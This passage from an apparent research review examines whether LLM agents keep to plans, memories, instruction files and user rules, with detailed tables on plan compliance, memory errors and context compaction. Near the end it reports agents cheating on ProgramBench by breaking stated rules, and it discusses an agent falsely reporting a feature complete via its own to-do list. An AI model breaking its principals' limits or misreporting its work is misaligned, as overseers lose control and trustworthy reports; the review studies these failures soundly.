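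Another agent found the code, changed it and submitted the change without any tests. Its coverage is 0.5, and its order is also 0.5 because the formula divides by all four phases. Skipping a phase therefore lowers both coverage and order, and the agent's score is 0.63. An agent that completes all four phases in order and also runs the project's existing tests gets only 0.93, even though running those tests is a sensible precaution. The score also doesn't measure quality, so a useless test counts as much as a good one.

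### Compliance and success

With the standard plan, the results were as follows.

| Model | Tasks solved | Compliance when solved | Compliance when unsolved | Hard tasks, solved | Hard tasks, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

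Liu and colleagues conclude that following the plan helps every agent solve more tasks, but these figures only weakly support that. Overall, compliance on solved and unsolved tasks never differs by more than 0.04, and GPT-5 mini complied slightly less on the tasks it solved. Two models show a wide gap on hard tasks, but an agent that can't find a bug may never reach validation, in which case its failure would explain the low compliance.

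Removing the plan is a better test of what it contributes. All four models solved fewer tasks without it. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which mostly followed the same steps without being told to, although GPT-5 mini often skipped the step of reproducing the issue. The drop was larger for the DeepSeek models, especially DeepSeek-R1. Without a plan, these models tended to find the code, change it and submit, and their runs were shorter. The plan seems to have kept them from stopping too soon, even though they did not follow it very closely.

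The plan also did some harm. Without the plan, each model solved between 11 and 34 tasks that it had not solved with the plan. Much of this was chance, but each model had failed between 4 and 16 of these tasks in all three of its runs with the plan. Liu and colleagues found that agents following the plan had often written a wrong test for the bug and then kept changing the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, they skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers suspect the models may have remembered some of these fixes from training data.

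### Missing and extra phases

An incomplete plan could be worse than none. When the plan left out the step of reproducing the bug, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less often than they did with no plan, and they solved notably fewer tasks. They seem to have treated the omission as an instruction to skip the step. This is close to Bratman's idea that a plan rules options out, though here it ruled out a useful one. Leaving out validation hurt GPT-5 mini badly, because it relied on that phase to catch its wrong patches. The same omission did little harm to DeepSeek-V3, which often skipped validation anyway.

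DeepSeek-R1 also did much worse with altered plans, but for a different reason. In 349 runs where the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote its tool calls as plain text instead of in the required format, and the scaffold ended many of those runs. It made the same error in 413 runs where the plan merely added a request to summarize the changes at the end. These failures show that a small change to the prompt can disrupt a model's use of tools, but they are poor evidence about planning.

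The request for a summary made almost no difference to the other three models. In another setting, agents were told to run the project's existing tests at the beginning and end. This had little effect on GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which often ran those tests already. DeepSeek-V3 did worse, probably because the long test output at the start led it to set up the test environment instead of looking for the bug.

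When the plan put patching before reproducing the bug, DeepSeek-V3 solved 196 tasks, compared with 191 under the standard plan. The gain disappeared on tasks where its results with the standard plan had been the same every time. Devstral-small kept reproducing bugs first, regardless of the plan.

### Reminders and harder tasks

Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. Liu and colleagues say the reminders kept agents from getting sidetracked, for example by exploring unrelated folders. Compliance with the plan's phases rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three models, so those three improved without following the plan more closely. Unlike Serval's experiment on counting, this one did not compare the reminders with neutral text of the same length, so some of the benefit could have come from the interruption itself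 rather than the plan's content.

Compliance fell by an average of 13% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks are less likely to be in the models' training data. Agents gave up early on reproducing bugs, and the DeepSeek models often went back and forth between navigation and patching without reaching validation. Agents may comply less when a task is hard, or they may have learned the routine partly from the more familiar tasks, but the comparison can't separate these explanations. It also covers only 31 tasks, which the researchers chose because at least one model had solved them with the standard plan. That choice favours the standard plan in any comparison of success rates.

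### What compliance shows

An agent can comply with a plan just because it usually works that way. Devstral-small had the highest compliance score with the standard plan, but it went through much the same phases without a plan. Bratman and colleagues distinguish between a plan an agent has adopted and a recipe it knows, and we can't tell from the score which of the two the agent was following.

Plans that conflict with a model's habits are more informative, and putting one in the prompt changed what the agent did only in some cases. When the plan put running the existing tests first, GPT-5 mini followed that order but Devstral-small did not. Both models reproduced fewer bugs when the plan left that phase out.

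A low score isn't always a fault either. If the library agent's plan requires a failing test before every change, and the bug is a misspelt word in an email, skipping the test would lower the agent's score but do no harm. GPT-5 mini showed something like this judgement, since it reproduced bugs more often as the tasks got harder. The compliance formula doesn't take into account why an agent departed from its plan. To tell judgement from forgetting, researchers would have to check whether the agent had learned something that justified the departure.

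### Plans that agents write for themselves

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write a plan for each task, then placed that plan in the context of an ordinary ReAct loop. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on household tasks in ALFWorld, bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, and web tasks in Mind2Web and WebArena.

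Ordinary code compared each plan with the agent's actions. It counted a plan as kept if every scorable step had a matching action in the declared order, even with other actions in between. Agents kept 12% to 45% of their plans on three of the benchmarks, depending on the model, and 42% to 68% on WebArena.

Agents kept to longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 39.2% of its plans with four or five steps and 10.0% of those with eight to ten. The compounding-error formula explains much of that fall, since one missed step is enough to fail. Under the formula, doubling the length of a plan squares the chance of keeping to it, which would reduce 39.2% to about 15%. The fall was steeper in ALFWorld, where Gemma kept to 49.6% of its plans with four or five steps and none of those with eight to ten. The formula predicts about 25% for the longer plans.

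These rates are rough. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on 71% of them, and their kappa was only 0.35, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The code agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

One run shows why it is hard to judge whether an agent kept its plan. The agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can, and its plan contained two routes, one for a tomato in the fridge and one for a tomato on the countertop. It opened the fridge, then went to the countertop and found the tomato there. It heated the tomato but kept opening, closing and using the microwave, and its recorded actions end before it reached the garbage can. A single verdict would not distinguish the reasonable change of route from the failure to finish.

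Having a plan in the context made little difference to success. Across three models and four benchmarks, giving agents their own plan raised the success rate in six of the 12 comparisons and lowered it in the other six. The largest gain was 4.4 percentage points and the largest loss was 2.4. The plans themselves looked good. In ALFWorld, another model gave DeepSeek-V4's plans an average score of 2.84 out of 3, but the agent solved only 48% of the tasks.

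### Software that carries out the plan

Oota and colleagues then replaced the ordinary loop with software that enforces the plan. They built four versions:

- Predefined: the agent writes a complete plan and the software works through it without changes.
- Sequential: the agent carries out one step, looks at the result and revises the remaining steps.
- Hierarchical: one copy of the model divides the task into subgoals and gives them to other copies.
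- Search: the agent writes up to four alternative plans, tries each from a fresh start, and a model acting as judge picks the best attempt.

The results for DeepSeek-V4 in ALFWorld show how little completing a plan can have to do with completing the task.

| Version | Average share of the plan carried out | Runs that completed the whole plan | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined | 87% | 58.7% | 55.6% |
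| Sequential | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |
| Hierarchical | 81% | 37.1% | 84.0% |
| Search | 99.6% | 98.5% | 91.8% |

Across all three models, agents carried out an average of 79% to 100% of each plan, and completed the whole plan in 30% to 100% of runs. The highest figures are partly a result of how the planning methods work and how completion was measured. A sequential agent can rewrite its remaining steps, so it rarely leaves any unfinished, and the figures for search are based on alternative plans tried instead of steps. Hierarchical plans were much longer, with about 13 steps for DeepSeek-V4, and agents often used up their budget before finishing them. Agents with hierarchical plans still solved more tasks than those that finished every step of a short plan.

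In ALFWorld, enforcement raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 48.0% with the plan in its context to 91.8% with search. The hierarchical and search versions had a modest advantage on short tasks and a larger one on longer tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the best version was hierarchical, and it raised the same model's success rate only from 36.0% to 44.2%.

Search makes several attempts at a task, so the researchers also gave an agent without a plan three attempts and had the same judge pick the best. Search still led by 12 to 38 percentage points in ALFWorld and by 15 to 23 on WebArena, so the extra attempts don't explain all of its lead there. But search only works on tasks that can be restarted from the beginning. The library agent could use it to compare four versions of its expiry code, but not four versions of an email to members, because trying each version would mean sending it.

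The figures for the best version are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers identified it after seeing the results. When DeepSeek-V4 chose a version for each task itself, it solved 72.1% of the ALFWorld tasks, still far above 48.0%. On WebArena it solved 46.0%, slightly less than with the plan in its context. The models' choices did no better than the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks.

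The gains come from software that determines what happens next, and the model itself did not get better at keeping to a plan. The agent is therefore more coherent only if that software counts as part of it.

### Whole plans and step-by-step planning

The predefined and sequential versions also test planning horizon, which is how far ahead an agent commits itself. The agent fixes the whole plan at the start in the predefined version and reconsiders after every step in the sequential one. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved.

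| Benchmark | Model | Whole plan, fixed | Revised after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 55.6% | 63.3% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 55.0% | 66.2% |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 37.2% | 39.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6 | 30.3% | 23.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma-4 | 24.7% | 17.0% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 37.2% | 38.9% |
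| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 36.4% | 31.5% |
| WebArena | Gemma-4 | 29.0% | 36.4% |

Revising the plan helped every model in ALFWorld, where an agent doesn't know at the start where things are. On bug fixes, it helped DeepSeek-V4 slightly but lowered the scores of the other two models by between six and eight points. On Mind2Web, the differences were small for two models, while Gemma scored about three points higher with fixed plans.

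A possible explanation is that a weaker model spoils more than it fixes when it revises a plan, as sometimes happened in the experiments on self-correction. Oota and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest that constant reconsideration has drawbacks, as Bratman argued it does for people, and that their severity depends on the model and on how much it learns along the way.

### To-do lists

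Coding agents commonly keep to-do lists, but controlled tests of these lists are hard to find, and neither of these studies includes such a test. Developers' reports rarely separate the effect of the list from that of other changes, so they can't substitute for controlled tests.

The closest evidence covers only some of what a task list does. Repeating a plan every five steps, which resembles showing the agent its list again, raised success rates. But in Serval's counting experiment, software supplied the reminders, whereas an agent with a to-do list usually marks its own items as done. If the library agent ticks off "expiry" after writing code that removes nobody from the queue, the list will support its false report that the feature is complete.

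A good experiment would give the same model and scaffold the same long tasks under four conditions: no list, a list that the agent writes once and never sees again, a list that the software keeps showing, and a list whose items the software ticks only after a test passes. The second condition would show the effect of writing the plan down, the third would add the effect of seeing it again, and the fourth would show how much depends on the ticks being true. Researchers would also need to count tasks that the agent declared finished too early, since a to-do list is mainly meant to keep the agent from abandoning tasks.

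## Experiments that add or remove memory and notes

Researchers have tested to-do lists less often than other records, such as memories of past tasks, collections of advice and standing instruction files. These experiments keep the model the same and change what it can store or read. The results depend heavily on what the memory contains. Most of the experiments score only whether the agent succeeded, so they provide less evidence about consistency.

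### Raw records and distilled advice

In *AgentSpec*, Chen and colleagues divided an agent into modules for perception, memory, reasoning, reflection and action. All versions of a module accept and produce the same kinds of data, so the researchers could swap one version for another without rebuilding the rest of the agent. Their main test was DeliveryBench, where the agent works as a courier in a simulated city and is scored on its hourly profit.

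With GPT-5 mini as the model, the type of memory made a large difference to profit. A ReAct agent earned 8.54 an hour with a simple memory that mainly returned raw observations, and 30.67 with MemoryBank, which stores raw records along with summaries of experience and general lessons about the environment. The same change raised the profit of an agent that planned before acting from 6.18 to 26.78. The effect was weaker and less regular for an agent that used plain step-by-step reasoning. Since both versions had some memory, these figures measure the benefit of organising memory well rather than the benefit of adding it.

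Memory helped less consistently in MiniGrid, a set of short navigation puzzles with less to keep track of. In longer tasks, many agents failed because they lost track of what they had already done. In one household simulation, an agent that had put a pillow in its place mistook it for the next pillow to move, and kept picking it up and putting it down.

A more elaborate memory could also lower profit. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the delivery task. In one version of the training, the model summarised its history every eight actions and used the summary in its next decisions. The table gives the hourly profit of ReAct agents built on these models.

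| Memory | No extra training | Trained without summaries | Trained with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.00 | 5.62 | 5.83 |
| DynamicCheatsheet | −2.89 | 5.02 | 8.27 |
| MemoryBank | 2.90 | 4.03 | 7.07 |
| OpenClaw | 3.36 | 4.79 | 6.57 |

The model trained without summaries earned less with each of the structured memories than with the simple one. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had learned to act on one form of input and could not use the added text. Not every setting had repeated trials, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

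### Layers of memory in a card game

*AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests memory in an agent that plays Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which the player builds a deck and fights through a series of floors. People win about 16% of games at the lowest difficulty. The agent never sees a transcript of its earlier decisions. Before each decision, the software writes a new prompt from five layers: fixed instructions, the legal actions for the current situation, the relevant game rules, summaries of past games, and "skills". A skill is a piece of strategic advice that the software includes only when the skill's trigger fits the situation.

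Gemini 3.1 Pro played ten games with each of five versions. A win scores 100 points, and a loss scores one point for each floor reached plus about 17 for each boss defeated.

| Version | Wins | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced prompt, no skills or summaries | 3 of 10 | 70.4 |
| Full prompt, no skills or summaries | 4 of 10 | 69.6 |
| Full prompt, skills written by people | 6 of 10 | 85.5 |
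| Full prompt, skills filled in from templates | 6 of 10 | 83.3 |
| Full prompt, skills written by people, summaries of past games | 6 of 10 | 82.1 |

The agent won six of ten games with skills and three of ten in the most basic version, but Cheng and colleagues don't call the difference significant. If skills had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear about 37% of the time. Pooling all the versions with skills (18 wins in 30 games) and without them (7 in 20) lowers that chance to about 15%, still well above the usual 5% threshold. The basic version also had a different prompt, so the fairer comparison is with the other version without skills, which won four games. A gap at least as large as the one between four and six wins would appear about 66% of the time. To have a good chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, the researchers would have needed roughly 40 games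 per version.

Summaries of past games added no wins. If the skills did help, much of the benefit may have come from the people who wrote them, and the experiment would then provide little evidence about whether an agent benefits from its own notes. In a separate test, agents that updated their memory after each game attempted difficulty levels as high as 6 to 8, while those that did not stopped at levels 2 to 4. But the highest level an agent attempts can depend on a few lucky wins.

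### Moving one model's memory to another

Cheng and colleagues then gave the summaries and skills developed for Gemini to two other models. If the agent's competence came mostly from this stored text, the other models should play much better with it.

| Model | Score without the store | Score with the store | Wins without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4 | 82.1 | 3 of 10, 6 of 10 |
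| Qwen 3.6 27B | 14.6 | 26.9 | 0 of 5, 0 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3 | 33.8 | 0 of 5, 0 of 5 |

The store seems to have helped Qwen and hurt DeepSeek, but five games are too few to be sure of either. With the store, the 95% interval is 13.8 to 41.9 for Qwen's score and 21.7 to 45.9 for DeepSeek's, and each interval includes that model's score without the store. The versions with the store also had the fuller prompt, so memory was not the only change.

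The gap between models is much clearer than the effect of the store. Gemini scored more than twice as much without the store as either of the other models did with it, so most of the competence came from the model. A skill can include advice to save health for a boss, but the model still has to work out which cards will do that in the current fight. This fits the objection that the same model has to use the record. Stored text could still supply competence in other cases, since exact procedures might transfer better than strategic advice.

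### Instruction files for coding agents

The instruction files that coding agents load are usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. They might cover the project's layout, how to run the tests and the conventions for new code. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They ran four combinations of model and coding agent on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects have no such files, and on 138 new tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written one.

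Compared with having no file, files that the agents generated for themselves lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks. Developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, though developers' files did significantly better than generated ones. Generated files raised the cost of a task by 20% to 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%.

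The agents followed the instruction files. They used a package manager called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more files. But project overviews did not help them reach the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini spent steps searching for the instruction file and rereading it, although the text was already in its context window.

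In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) compared three ways of giving instructions to Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent attempted each task three times under every condition.

| Instructions | Claude Code, 15 tasks | Codex, 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file always in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Files to consult when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

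These results can't rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculates that a study of this size would detect even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point improvement would take 120 to 200 tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues' larger study gives better evidence that any general benefit is small, at least for projects in Python, which models already handle well.

### Why agents can follow a file and still fail

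Khatri examined attempts that failed only a few tests and found that missing knowledge about the project did not explain the failures. In one task, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but its code waited for a request to fail and then retried. In another, the agent built most of an optimisation correctly but introduced a bug. An instruction file can include the right test command, but running that command doesn't give the agent the skill to design the feature. Khatri reran two such tasks on both agents, and the project's instruction file never turned a consistent failure into a success.

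Instructions can also save an agent time without much change in its success rate. One project's instruction file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without instructions, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt and 1.67 times when it could consult files. Its average time fell from about 45 minutes to 34, and its overall success rate hardly changed. The saving appeared for only one agent on one project, and Khatri found it after looking through the data, so it needs a separate test.

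Conversely, an agent can break an instruction and still pass every test. For example, if the library agent added the forbidden column to the members table, any test of the waiting list would still pass. Success rates therefore don't fully measure the value of an instruction file. When the file sets limits, researchers need to check directly whether the agent kept to them.

### Facts that change between sessions

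Unlike instruction files, which mostly hold advice that stays the same, other memories hold facts that change, and an agent can act on an old version. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tests this through the agent's actions. In one session, for example, a customer and a support agent agree on a partial refund, but the customer asks the agent not to issue it yet. In a later session, the agent has to issue the right amount without being told it again. In the hardest tasks, the amount changes between the two sessions.

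Agents without memory never completed a task that depended on an earlier session. The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini acted correctly on facts that had changed. The ranges cover results from customer support, IT work and personal assistance.

| Memory | Success on changed facts |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts of earlier sessions | 95–100% |
| Search for similar past records | 35–70% |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 70–100% |
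| Store that overwrites old facts | 75–100% |
| Overwriting store plus search | 50–80% |

Search performed poorly because it returned old and new values together without marking which were current. Adding search to the overwriting store brought back old values that the store had removed. In 55 of the search episodes, the text the agent received included the latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the automatic check missed some cases where the agent used the value in a different format.

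In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) found the same weakness with 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. A standard similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but the outdated version stayed in the results and often misled the models that read them. Murshed also compared two memories that returned the same top result for every question. When the records showed no dates, answers based on the memory that had discarded old versions were 29.5 percentage points more accurate with one model and 65.6 points more accurate with another.

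A change can also affect facts that nobody has updated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested 400 such cases and found that models had trouble recognising when one change should invalidate related memories. The models also often accepted questions that assumed the old situation still held.

### Mistakes copied from stored experience

Many agents store finished tasks and use them as examples for later ones. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested what happens when some of those examples are wrong. They used three agents: one answered questions about medical records, one planned a car's path and one identified network attacks. Most runs used GPT-4o mini. All versions of each agent started with the same examples but had different rules for adding new ones.

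| Rule for adding examples | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add none | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add tasks that a model judges successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add tasks that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new for two of the agents and made almost no difference for the third. To test whether errors in the examples caused the harm, the researchers reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but with correct answers in place of its stored ones. Performance was better from the start, and the gap widened over time for the agents that stored everything or relied on a model's judgement. In another run, adding random errors to the starting examples made performance fall quickly within 500 tasks, even though the agent added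 nothing to its memory.

Deleting examples that had repeatedly led to poor results helped when the software could compare those results with correct answers, raising the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a model judged the results instead, deletion lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. Agents in real use rarely have correct answers to check against, so the best figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a developer should expect.

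Errors in stored facts can spread in the same way. *MemDoctor* (2026) changed values in an agent's memory and traced them to its answers. The changes raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the false values were still in memory. When the model was asked for a diagnosis without being told that an answer was wrong, it found no problem in two thirds of these cases. But this is weak evidence against coherence in cases where nothing else in its context contradicted the false value.

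An agent can also draw a wrong lesson from experience and store it as a rule. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) gave three models ten rounds of practice on household games, online shopping and simple science experiments, then tested them on new tasks. On average, agents solved 53.5% of the new tasks when they stored full records of past attempts, 49.0% when they stored rules drawn from those records, and 49.3% when they stored both. The best agents solved 59.9%. They stored only the records, wrote advice for the current task when it seemed useful, and then discarded the advice.

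The paper's title overstates the harm. A plain ReAct agent solved only about 41% of tasks, so most memories were better than none. The loss came from storing the rules for reuse. When agents wrote the same kind of advice but stored it, Llama 4 Scout's success rate on the household games fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, while Qwen3-Coder-Next's fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

This seems to conflict with *AgentSpec*, where distilled lessons helped more than raw records. Distilled advice also helped in Wang and colleagues' study, provided the agent wrote it for the current task. A rule drawn from one task can depend on conditions that don't hold in the next, and storing the rule gives the agent more chances to misapply it.

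Wang and colleagues also suggest that a bad rule can return after it is deleted, because the agent stores a record of what it did while following the rule and later draws the same rule from that record. In their data, rules descended from harmful ones were more often harmful, by up to 55 percentage points. But they labelled a rule harmful if agents did worse when they had retrieved it, and agents may have retrieved some rules on harder tasks. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the error was passed on.

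A more direct test planted rules in memory before 30 tasks involving everyday apps. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% of the tasks with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with wrong ones. It solved about one fewer task with wrong rules than with none, so the test is good evidence for storing correct advice but weak evidence of how much damage a wrong rule does.

### Consistency and success

*AgentSpec*, *AgenticSTS* and the study by Wang and colleagues measured success or profit, not contradiction or persistence. The two studies of instruction files also measured how agents worked, and Gloaguen and colleagues checked whether agents used the tools their files named, which tests whether they keep to an instruction, but only within one task. Mishra and Mishra came closest to testing persistence across sessions, since their agents had to act on something agreed earlier. *MemDoctor* tracked the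 persistence of false values. Murshed and Chao and colleagues tested whether models used outdated facts, which is related to contradiction but doesn't show whether an agent contradicts its own statements or breaks its promises.

Xiong and colleagues measured another kind of consistency by comparing each new output with the stored output the agent had just read. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This held whether the agents stored everything or only successes, so memory made them more consistent with their past answers, even the wrong ones.

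## Experiments on what summaries keep and lose

Unlike a memory store, which gives an agent extra text to read, compaction replaces some of the agent's text with a shorter summary, usually in the middle of a job. Researchers can compare the text before and after to check whether the summary keeps the agent's task but omits the limits on what the agent may do.

### What happens during compaction

Anthropic's *Compaction* documents a service in which the model writes a summary once a conversation passes a threshold, 150,000 tokens by default, and continues from that summary instead of the full history. The default prompt instructs the model to write down anything helpful for continuing the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It doesn't mention rules or limits, though developers can replace it. For the library agent, "the queue is done and the emails are half done" fits these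 instructions, but "Don't change the members table" may not, because it isn't clearly a state, a next step or a learning.

After compaction, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reloads most of what it read at startup, so a rule in a standing instruction file should come back even if the summary omits it. A rule that the user typed into the conversation comes back only if the summary includes it. OpenAI's compaction returns an encrypted result, so developers can't easily check what survived.

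### Task scores under repeated compaction

Salle and colleagues tested compaction on long tasks, running every model in the open-source coding agent OpenCode. The tasks were to reproduce research papers (PaperBench), rebuild existing programs without their source code (ProgramBench) and train small language models (PostTrainBench). Of the four models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have context windows of about a million tokens, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex has one of 400,000. The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rarely used enough text to trigger compaction, so its results are uninformative.

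The researchers first varied the threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest, each model averaged two compactions or fewer. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 on PaperBench with thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more, but 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench scores stayed flat, and the PostTrainBench results were too variable to show an effect for any model.

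Salle and colleagues then compared five methods at the lowest threshold. The PaperBench scores were as follows.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-summary | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Self-summary, with old tool results cleared | Little change | Little change |
| Self-summary, with the full history saved to disk | Little change | 0.24 |
| Self-summary, with earlier reasoning removed first | 0.43 | Little change |
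| Summary by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same with every method, and no method clearly beat the plain self-summary on any benchmark. An agent may not look for a detail unless something indicates that one is missing, so saving the history to a file may not make compaction lossless, even when the summary gives the file's location.

These results come from only three papers, two programs and six training tasks, usually with two runs per setting. The scores exclude runs that produced no valid submission. The highest compaction threshold was 38% of a million-token window, while scaffolds usually compact at 90% or more, so the study doesn't cover what happens when a very large window is nearly full.

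Compaction can hurt performance more when the window is small. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, tested agents whose longest inputs averaged less than 10,000 tokens after compaction. The scaffold kept only the user's request, the summary and the latest action with its result. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 84.1% of runs with its full history and 76.8% with summaries. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell from 78.6% to 64.3%. On a set of office tasks, however, another model, MiniMax-M3, did slightly better with summaries than without them.

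### Rules missing from the summaries

Each ProgramBench task comes with three rules. The agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. These rules appear only in the first message, which compaction removes. Salle and colleagues had a model check every summary for each rule. A person who checked 110 summaries mostly agreed with the model, and most of the disagreements suggested that the summaries lost rules slightly more often than the model reported.

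On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth left out 2.65. The number missing varied widely between models.

| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number of rules missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

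Losses can build up from one summary to the next, but the averages probably exaggerate the increase. Claude Opus 4.6 compacted less often than the GPT models, so the figures for late summaries come mostly from the models that drop more rules. OpenCode's prompt explicitly asks for constraints and preferences that should persist, so a careless prompt does not explain the losses.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection, in which people gave agents instructions as the work went on. Of 269 instructions that still applied when compaction happened, 19% were missing from the next summary. Summaries dropped 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of limits on scope, such as leaving a certain file alone, but only 6.2% of feature requirements, such as adding a warning to a page.

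The sample had only 39 instructions about how to work, so their true loss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 52%. Even the low end is well above the rate for features. A second judge model, from a different family, gave an overall loss rate of 24.5% and a similar gap between features and the other two categories.

### Why progress survives

Salle and colleagues call current benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal is fixed and the agent's work stays on disk. After compaction, the agent can reread its code and run its tests to find out what is left to do. A rule that appeared only in the conversation cannot be recovered this way. The library agent can find the unfinished email code in the project's folder, but no file there contains the ban on changing the members table.

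That explains why scores hold up, but not why models leave the rules out of their summaries even though the summaries have room for three short sentences. Salle and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it needs the rules "only to continue correctly". Repetition could also be part of the reason, because a feature comes up whenever the agent works on it, while a user may mention a limit only once.

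### Why another study found much heavier losses

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that repetition helped constraints survive. When they inserted constraints such as "draft emails but let me send them" into long conversations, only 17% survived compaction on average. In real coding sessions, 81% of instructions survived.

Much of the difference comes from how hard the test was. The researchers usually stated a constraint once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens, and the compacted text was on average 182 times shorter than the original. They built many of the histories by joining separate conversations, about 128 for each chat history, so a constraint from the first could easily look irrelevant by the end. With only 10,000 tokens of agent history, the best summarisers kept around 90% of constraints.

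Most of the models were also small, with downloadable weights. GPT-5.4 mini, tested on histories of 220,000 tokens, kept from 6.7% to 98% of constraints, depending on the summary prompt and the kind of conversation. One prompt, which had a section for constraints and preferences, produced both the highest figure, on research tasks, and the lowest, on chats.

The 17% average also includes two methods that write no summary. One keeps only the latest five turns, like the sliding windows in the running-sum experiments, and the other deletes individual tokens. Both lost almost every constraint. Without them, the average is about 23%.

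These features of the test don't fully explain the losses. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real bug reports and feature requests, by compacting the coding runs that followed. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. These runs were not joined together, but the models were again small and the summaries again very short compared with the original text.

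Constraints also lost influence without compaction. Wang and colleagues gave a model questions with two possible answers, one of which respected the constraint. With the constraint at the start of the full history, the model chose that answer 59% to 71% of the time, depending on the kind of conversation. It did so 46% to 51% of the time when the history contained no constraint, and at least 93% of the time when the constraint came immediately before the question. A rule at the top of a very long context may have little effect even before a summary drops it.

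### Whether agents break the rules they lose

A rule missing from a summary matters only if the agent later has a chance to break it. Salle and colleagues caution that cheating in their ProgramBench runs began before the first summary, so lost rules can't explain why it started. An agent that is already cheating may also have little reason to restate the rule in its summary, so the cheating could cause the omission.

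The counts support this caution only for Claude Opus 4.6, which broke a rule before its first compaction in 10 of its 12 rule-breaking runs. GPT-5.4 did so in only one of 11, and GPT-5.3-Codex in none of 10. Most of the GPT models' violations came after a summary had dropped the relevant rule. But these models dropped most rules in almost every summary, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the omission caused the violation.

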